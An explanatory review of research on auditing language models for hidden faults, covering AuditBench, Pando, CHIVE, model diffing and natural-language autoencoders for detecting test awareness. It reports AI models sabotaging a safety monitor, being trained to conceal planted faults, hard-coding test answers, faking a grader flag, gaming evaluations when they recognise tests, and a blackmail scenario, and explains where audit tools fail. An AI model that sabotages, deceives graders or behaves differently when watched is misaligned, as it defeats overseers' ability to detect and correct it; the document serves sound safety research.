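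Bowman identified all five correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and did so by deleting the patterns the monitor was supposed to detect. Petri on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but its overall reports and average scores obscured that evidence because they covered thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

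All three saboteurs acted openly at least some of the time, and none had learned to hide its sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model that sabotaged more subtly or recognised the audit would be harder to catch.

### AuditBench

Each of these games used a handful of models, so a single unusual model could decide the result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and hard-coding the answers to programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations in which an assistant showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with it.

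Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. The lighter training had a model imitate answers from which another model had removed any confession. The harder training also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. This gives

14 behaviours × 2 ways of planting × 2 kinds of secrecy training = 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model through chat alone or through chat and one of 12 tools, which made 13 configurations. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration. In each run, the agent wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

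| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's message or continuing plain text, with prompts the agent wrote itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| An activation pattern meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
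| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |

The three best configurations use the same output methods as the second row, but add a helper model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all and returns the results. The agent can give the helper a hint about what to look for.

Most of the improvement came from the models that had learned their behaviour from documents. By having these models continue plain text from helper-written prompts, the researchers found 86.6% of behaviours in those with lighter secrecy training and 82.6% in those with harder training. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents describing its fault may well reproduce parts of them when given the beginning of a document,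 so the 58.0% partly reflects how the researchers planted the behaviours.

The five internal tools also did best on document-trained models with lighter secrecy training, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training. On models with the harder secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones.

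The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and given the harder secrecy training. On these, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. If faults in future models are this well hidden, neither the internal tools nor the output tools in *AuditBench* will help an auditor much.

### How the tools helped with one behaviour

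One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when a user brings up specific legislation. On the document-trained model with lighter secrecy training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had sparse autoencoders. These showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. Further questions showed that the model was biased against regulating AI in particular.

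Activation oracles led the auditor to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. Prefilling and plain-text continuation, both with helper-written prompts, each did so in 15. A rise from 1 to 8 is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 14 and 15 is not meaningful with so few runs. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so the tools may do less well on a new model.

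The internal tools did not help expose a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and chat alone rarely exposed it. When the helper's prompts had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version. Both versions had the lighter secrecy training.

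### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

Before any agent used the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also measured whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this measure often failed to improve the agent's results, and the researchers give several reasons for this.

The agent sometimes ignored a good tool or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could make the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could prefill answers, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model did this work for the agent, which accounts for much of the difference between 35% and 58%.

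A noisy tool could also draw the agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios focus on dramatic cases of sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours resemble these. The scenarios still helped when a model agreed with users who were wrong. The agent found this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without. But when a model withheld information to protect animals, the agent found the behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without. The honesty pattern did more damage because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

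The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. On the model that hard-coded test answers, sparse autoencoders showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who knew about hard-coding would have seen the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. The agent also misread evidence from outputs. Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for flattery.

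### A weak investigator with unequal tools

A more capable agent might have used all of these tools better. It could write its own varied prompts, making the helper model less important, and it might recognise hard-coding from a feature about programming contests. Sheshadri and colleagues expect ready-made help to become less beneficial as agents improve. The ranking of tools in *AuditBench* therefore partly reflects how easy they are for a small model to use.

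The comparison was also uneven, because the sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the activation oracles always analysed the same 50 general prompts and the agent couldn't choose others, while the helper model wrote new prompts each time and could follow the agent's hints. A model that behaves differently only with Anthropic's researchers may not represent this internally when someone asks about its goals. Internal tools might have done better on such behaviours if the agent could have run them on a suspicious conversation.

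The scoring was generous to every method. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the agent could not lose marks for flagging a harmless model, whereas the blue team in the sandbagging game wrongly flagged three. A successful run could also include nine wrong guesses alongside the right one, and in a real audit somebody would have to investigate all ten.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

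Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave a trace in the activations even when the model processes unrelated text, so internal tools may succeed by detecting the fine-tuning rather than the planted fault. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early draft, where they trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in ordinary conversations, and internal tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated examples as relevant ones.

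Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models within each group showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four tools that analyse a model's internals, including activation oracles.

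The tools' success varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original post-training data than when they added them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Real faults such as hard-coding arise during a model's main training, so the tests that worked the quirk into that training are probably more realistic. Quirks in such small models may still be a poor guide to faults in large ones.

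Organisers could make their models more realistic. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that a model with a planted fault has kept its general abilities and still has natural-looking reasoning and activations. They planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases, and found that training on preferences between pairs of answers changed the models less than training them to imitate examples. Training can also introduce unplanned faults. Some of the first *AuditBench* models would finish an answer and then write the user's reply, because of a bug in the data for the harder secrecy training. The *AuditBench* researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

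Researchers using internal tools have also struggled with faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers because of the names of the function's inputs. When the researchers changed these from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

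The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. The agent saw the conversation, and in some trials it could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions, even when the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far more capable than the agent in *AuditBench*.

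Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think planted faults are easier because they put something out of place in the activations. If a model's activations represent the word "gold" when nobody has mentioned gold, an auditor can guess that "gold" is the model's secret. With the random-number function, the cause was already in the prompt, and the tools had to show how it was connected to the mistake. They usually identified the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoders' output described the link in only 0.6% of cases.

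That experiment covers only causes that someone can test by editing a prompt, but auditors need internal tools most where no such test exists. The agent also could not alter activations, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Within those limits, the experiment suggests that the successes of internal tools in auditing games overstate how much the same tools would help in auditing a real model.

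The way a fault was planted can also help output methods. In *AuditBench*, having a model continue plain text worked well largely on models that had learned their faults from documents. A model that learned hard-coding during reinforcement learning, because the grader failed to catch it, would have no such documents to repeat.

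## Whether internal readings add to what a transcript shows

An internal tool that reveals a model's secret word may not have been needed, because an auditor who began the model's answer with "My secret is:" might have got the same word. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. Elicitation means drawing information out of a model by prompting it, and a confounder is an alternative explanation for a result. Researchers who compare an internal tool with no tool, or with a few poor questions, may credit the tool with something a good question would also have revealed. To measure what the tool adds, they have to compare an auditor who has only a transcript with one who has the same transcript and the tool's reading.

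### The most a reading can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the gain. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. The auditor has a transcript D of earlier questions and answers, and the model's own explanation V. Adding an internal reading W can raise the best achievable share of correct predictions by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I is the information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

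For example, suppose the transcript and explanation leave the chance of "yes" at 50%. The reading then moves it to 55% half the time and to 45% the other half. The reading carries

I = 0.55 ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005 nats,

so the limit is √(½ × 0.005) = √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Here the auditor gains all of it, and is right 55% of the time instead of 50%. But suppose the chance of "yes" starts at 60% and the reading moves it to 65% or 55%. The reading carries almost the same amount of information, but the auditor guesses "yes" either way and gains nothing.

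If a reading only repeats what is in the transcript, I is zero and so is the possible gain. But this limit applies only to an auditor who makes perfect use of the evidence. Real auditors overlook things, so a tool that points them to something in the transcript can help them by more than the limit. A measured gain therefore doesn't prove that the reading contained anything new.

### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

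To measure the gain in practice, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The decisions were whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. For instance, a model might violate the policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

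A third of the models learned to give their true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason based on facts the rule didn't use, such as the user's trust score. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

Two language models served as the auditor. GPT-5.1 received a model's answers to ten random inputs and proposed a rule, which GPT-4.1 used to predict the model's answers to 90 more inputs. In some trials, GPT-5.1 also received one extra kind of evidence about the same ten inputs, either an explanation or the output of one internal tool. The researchers obtained the explanations by prefilling "yes, because" or "no, because".

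| Extra evidence | Correct predictions, true reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

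When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked better than any internal tool. When they gave false reasons or none, the two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points. These methods, one of which is relevance patching, estimate how strongly the answer depends on each fact. The other tools added nothing reliable, given a margin of error of about two points on each figure.

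Relevance patching helped more with identifying which facts mattered than with predicting the model's answers. On models that gave no reasons, it raised a score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. But to predict an answer, the auditor also needed to know the thresholds, such as whether the model's decision changed at a risk of 60 or 70. When the rules used four facts, the auditor predicted only 57–61% of answers correctly with any method.

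The gain also depended on how much the auditor could already learn from the transcript. When the auditor saw three answers instead of ten, relevance patching raised its score by about 10 points on models that gave false reasons or none.

The gain looks smaller next to one of the study's baselines, a simple program written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, a series of checks on individual facts. The program generated many trees, kept those that fitted the ten known answers, and took a majority vote. Without any internal reading, it scored 77.1% on models that gave no reasons and 78.5% on those that gave false ones, close to relevance patching's scores. A real auditor wouldn't know the form of the rule, so the comparison favours the program. Still, it suggests that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the ten answers, and that the tool partly made up for this.

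### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool's scores depend on. In 80 of the car-buying models, they scored each fact with each tool. A fact might score high because of which fact it is or because the rule uses it, and the score is useful to the auditor only in the second case.

With the logit lens, the identity of the fact explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that fact accounted for another 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%, and with plain gradients they were 5% and 19%. The researchers conclude that gradients track how the model reaches its decision, while most of the other readings reflect how it represents the input. For example, a model has to represent a car's colour to process the description, whether or not colour affects the decision.

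An auditor could also discover which facts matter by changing one at a time and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The auditors in *Pando* couldn't do this because the researchers chose the inputs at random. A gradient estimates the effect of a small change, so its advantage might shrink if auditors could make the changes themselves. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting auditors choose their inputs.

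A coding agent also searched for a better tool. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, but the best beat relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no new kind of signal.

### Tools that put activations into words

Some tools use a language model to describe another model's activations, but the describing model also has knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods on questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama, the better method averaged 64%, the same as Llama given only the original text. With Ministral, another small model, the method averaged 61%, compared with 68% for the text alone.

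The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food. A describing model that had not seen the biographies never recovered any of these facts from the trained model's activations. They also tried the reverse, where the describing model had learned such facts and the model under study had not. The describing model gave the "right" answer in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the question. It must have been using its own knowledge or guessing, because the model under study didn't know the answers.

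*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* identifies a related problem. Activation oracles are trained mostly to predict the words near an activation, so an oracle can seem to answer a question about a model's internal state when it is only paraphrasing the nearby text.

Some evidence suggests that internal readings can add to what a transcript shows. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen could not report when asked directly.

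But Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the descriptions. Internal readings may help an auditor that is no more capable than the model it is studying, but add little for a more capable auditor. This matters most to a developer auditing its best model, because the developer has no stronger model to read the transcripts.

### Causes of behaviour that nobody planted

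The test models in *Pando* had artificial rules, unlike the ordinary models in *Would this change your answer?* There, Karvonen and colleagues looked for the causes of odd behaviours with a procedure called CHIVE:

1. Collect 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have an AI investigator pick out an unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
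3. Let the investigator edit the prompt, collect 30 new answers and count how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
4. Have a judge check whether the results support the investigator's explanation.

The edits can separate possible causes of an error, as they did with the random-number function that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed. The function multiplies a random fraction by one input, "max", rounds down and adds the other input, "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b", or "multiplier" and "offset", nearly eliminated the mistake, but "upper" and "lower" produced it again. The arithmetic was the same each time, so the misleading names must have caused the error.

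The experiments also provided cases in which AI agents predicted whether an edit would substantially change the rate of the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the rate had changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed by at most 15.

In 81.4% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, using only the transcript. The figure was 81.0% when it could also use activation oracles, 80.8% with natural-language autoencoders and 81.2% with sparse autoencoders. More tool calls didn't help. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with natural-language autoencoders, falling from 79.3% to 65.4%.

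The readings did affect Opus's predictions. Natural-language autoencoders made it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

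The descriptions did contain some relevant information. A judge found a clue supporting the proposed cause in 47% of cases where the edit mattered, compared with 30% where it didn't. But adding these clues to the predictions Opus had made from the transcript raised its score by only 0.1 points. The transcript already contained nearly everything useful in them, which is an instance of the elicitation confounder.

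### What the CHIVE result leaves open

Predicting the effect of a prompt edit doesn't require an internal tool, since running the edit gives the answer. Karvonen and colleagues defend the task as a substitute for questions that nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. They argue that if a tool fails when the answers are known, it deserves less trust on questions that can't be checked. This is reasonable, but the transcript may be most informative on the very questions that a prompt edit can settle. The researchers also don't know the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

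The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the tools only read activations, and the only internal methods that helped in *Pando* were gradient-based. Activations may carry little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing consider this possibility because their improvements to natural-language autoencoders helped on most tests, but not on judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Researchers might need to trace the computation through the weights instead.

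Some defenders of these tools say they are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the explanation. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with their answers left untranslated. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving them any internal readings. For every behaviour, each model had the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This result does not count against one other use of the tools, which is scanning many transcripts for problems that nobody has noticed yet.

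### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Internal readings have done far better when researchers could compare a fine-tuned model with the original. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its difference translated into "cat" and "kitty", and with the difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with one about cat coffee.

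An AI agent with these readings and five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the readings also gave a detailed, mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

Better output methods might have narrowed this gap. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from invented documents, and in AuditBench the outputs of such models revealed much of their training when a helper model prompted them to continue plain text.

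The main problem is that the traces appear because the training is narrow. Minder and colleagues suggest that when every training example is about the same subject, a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. When they cancelled the difference in three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. Adding one unrelated document for each training document weakened the traces so much that the agent mostly failed. Broad training on ordinary conversations left little or no trace, so a fault that arises during a commercial model's main training probably wouldn't leave such clear traces.

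Researchers can also compare two models by their outputs alone. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected each pair of models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One method used a language model to list the differences between paired answers and group them. The other used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features that the answers activated in a separate model. The two methods did about equally well. Both revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice encouraged harmful actions, and that a preview version of one of Google's Gemini models used far more tables.

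Both methods missed a model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever affected the answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. But prefilling usually revealed the same kind of assumption in the earlier experiments on models with secrets, where the auditor knew what to look for.

### How the training of a test model changes the result

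Mixing in unrelated training data doesn't always make test models more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models. In each pair, both models showed the same quirk equally often, but only one had been trained with unrelated data. The extra data made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two pairs and more accurate in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

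Learning by imitation made a much larger difference. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly. The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style, which leaves detectable traces in a model trained on it but not in one that imitates that model. Most of their best results also required a copy of the model from before it learned the quirk, which auditors of a commercial model may not have.

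When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models that gave no reasons, they found evidence that more realistic models are not always harder to read. The released versions had lost some of their general ability. They scored 86% as well as the original Gemma in conversation, and a judge could often tell their reasoning from Gemma's. Some had adapted so strongly to one-word answers that they wrote nothing when asked for a reason.

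The retrained versions learned the same rules from preferences between pairs of answers. The models that regained the most general ability were also the ones where the logit lens improved most at helping auditors recover the rule. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that careless training can make a fault harder to find with an internal tool, as well as easier.

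How much internal tools help also depends on the fault. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with a planted bias in medical reasoning. All three of their internal tools helped the auditor find a racial bias, but the one that pushed the model towards honesty made an age bias harder to find. Wang and colleagues also advise against routinely mixing general conversations into the training data, because this made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, so there is no agreed method yet.

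### What a fair test would look like

Researchers could test whether a tool for reading a model's internals helps auditors discover that the model hard-codes the answers to coding tests. They could give two groups of equally capable auditors the same time and computing budget. Both groups would choose their own prompts, prefill the model's answers and use a helper model to write variations, but only one would have the tool. The auditors could then predict what the model would do on new coding tasks, which is harder to get right by luck than naming the behaviour somewhere in a list of ten guesses.

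The models would need as much care as the auditors. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each fault in several ways, including by imitation, and making sure the resulting models show it equally often. Wang and colleagues would also check that each model had kept its general abilities. Some models should have no planted fault, so that false alarms count against a tool. Auditors should have an earlier, clean copy of the model only if they would have one in a real audit.

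Tools that describe activations in words need a further check. Li and colleagues suggest using two models that respond differently to the same text. If a tool's description changes when researchers replace one model's activations with the other's, the difference can't have come from the text.

Tests with planted faults would still leave doubt about whether the results hold for natural ones. A developer could reduce that doubt by testing auditors on a fault it had just found in its training records, as Anthropic found the hard-coding in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer would know the right answer without having planted the fault, and the auditors could not have read about it if they received the model before the discovery was announced.

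## Models that recognise when they are being tested

A test of a model's outputs predicts its behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break that link. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate b in situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test cases, and the cases are otherwise alike, the test shows a misbehaviour rate of

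m = (1 − a) × b, so b = m / (1 − a).

If the model recognises half the cases, its true rate is twice the measured one. If it recognises 99% of them, the true rate is 100 times the measured one, and if it recognises them all, the test provides no information about the true rate. Someone who reads only transcripts can't be sure what share of cases the model recognises, because it may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

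### Stated awareness, unstated awareness and changed behaviour

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in a fictional company, where it learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails Kyle. A model might write in its chain of thought that the story looks contrived, which is stated awareness. Its activations might also represent the same suspicion without the model writing it down. In either case, the suspicion may not affect the model's behaviour, since a model that would never blackmail anyone acts the same whether or not it thinks the scenario is real.

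OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" as acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought and decide which cases qualify, but acknowledges that this can't prove what caused the behaviour. In separate research on metagaming, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought as training continues.

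Researchers can show that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour without looking at its internals. In a test quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, researchers added false labels to some tasks, indicating what kind of test it was or what behaviour the testers wanted. GPT-5 refused more often when the label indicated a test of dangerous hacking abilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final answer, though Ivanov thinks its chain of thought did show awareness of the test. This method works only for clues that the researchers think to plant. Anthropic has examined a model's activations to look for suspicions that the model forms by itself and doesn't write down.

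### How a natural-language autoencoder works

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models: a verbaliser that describes activations in words and a reconstructor that turns the descriptions back into activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair as follows:

1. They run the model under study on some text and copy its activation at one token and one layer.
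2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of that model, receives the activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the same model, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the original. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding.

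The researchers measure success as the fraction of the variation between activations that the rebuilt versions capture:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

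Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text broke off. This raised the score to about 0.3 or 0.4 before reinforcement learning began, but they acknowledge that it also introduced unknown biases.

The score doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, with information hidden in the choice or order of words. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

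### Signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 tests and on records of real use. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model check the 50 descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

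Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never said it suspected a test. In real conversations on Claude.ai, the figure was under 1%.

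Transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool are a better comparison for coding tests than those conversations. The method flagged 2 of 50 such transcripts, or 4%, and both were about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% is clearly higher than that, but the 16% may be only slightly higher.

Awareness on SWE-bench is also less worrying than awareness in safety tests. Some descriptions named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a well-known set of programming problems without behaving any worse elsewhere. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never stated it. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

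On the blackmail test, however, the autoencoder found awareness less often than the model stated it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions contained no sign of awareness even right beside a written suspicion. The tool can miss awareness that anyone reading the transcript would notice, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model believes a scenario is real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions, because a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

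### Checking the readings

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. Besides comparing tests with real use, they made the prompts in 11 tests more realistic. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

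They also changed the model's activations by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with being tested. On all six tests they tried, adding the pattern raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness.

The results with altered activations are partly circular. If researchers add an activation pattern derived from a prompt about testing, a good verbaliser should mention testing whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem, but a question with options A to D looks like an exam, so the verbaliser might be describing the text's format rather than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers tried to exclude such cases and found this the hardest part of designing the grader.

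The descriptions also contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't include it. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model suspects. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer a suspicion that the activation doesn't contain. It could also omit information that the activation does contain, because a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

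It takes less compute to show the model its own transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because the model might notice clues on a second look that it had missed before, or might answer dishonestly. Both are reasonable concerns, but the elicitation confounder applies here too. Researchers would have to compare the two methods on the same transcripts to find out what the autoencoder adds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler classifiers trained on activations might work.

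### Using the tool in audits

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before its release, and used other methods to check what they suggested. When an early version answered English prompts in other languages, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began using it. In five transcripts, the descriptions almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to search for and find the mistranslated training examples described earlier.

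In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, confirmed that the model had calculated the answer beforehand and relied on that more than on the calculator.

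Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, showed awareness of a grader during training. It had to complete a task without using macros (small stored programs), but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its visible text contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A reviewer could have caught the false label by reading the code, but not the apparent reason for it.

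These are selected successes. When Karvonen and colleagues tested such tools systematically on natural behaviour, the tools did not improve predictions.

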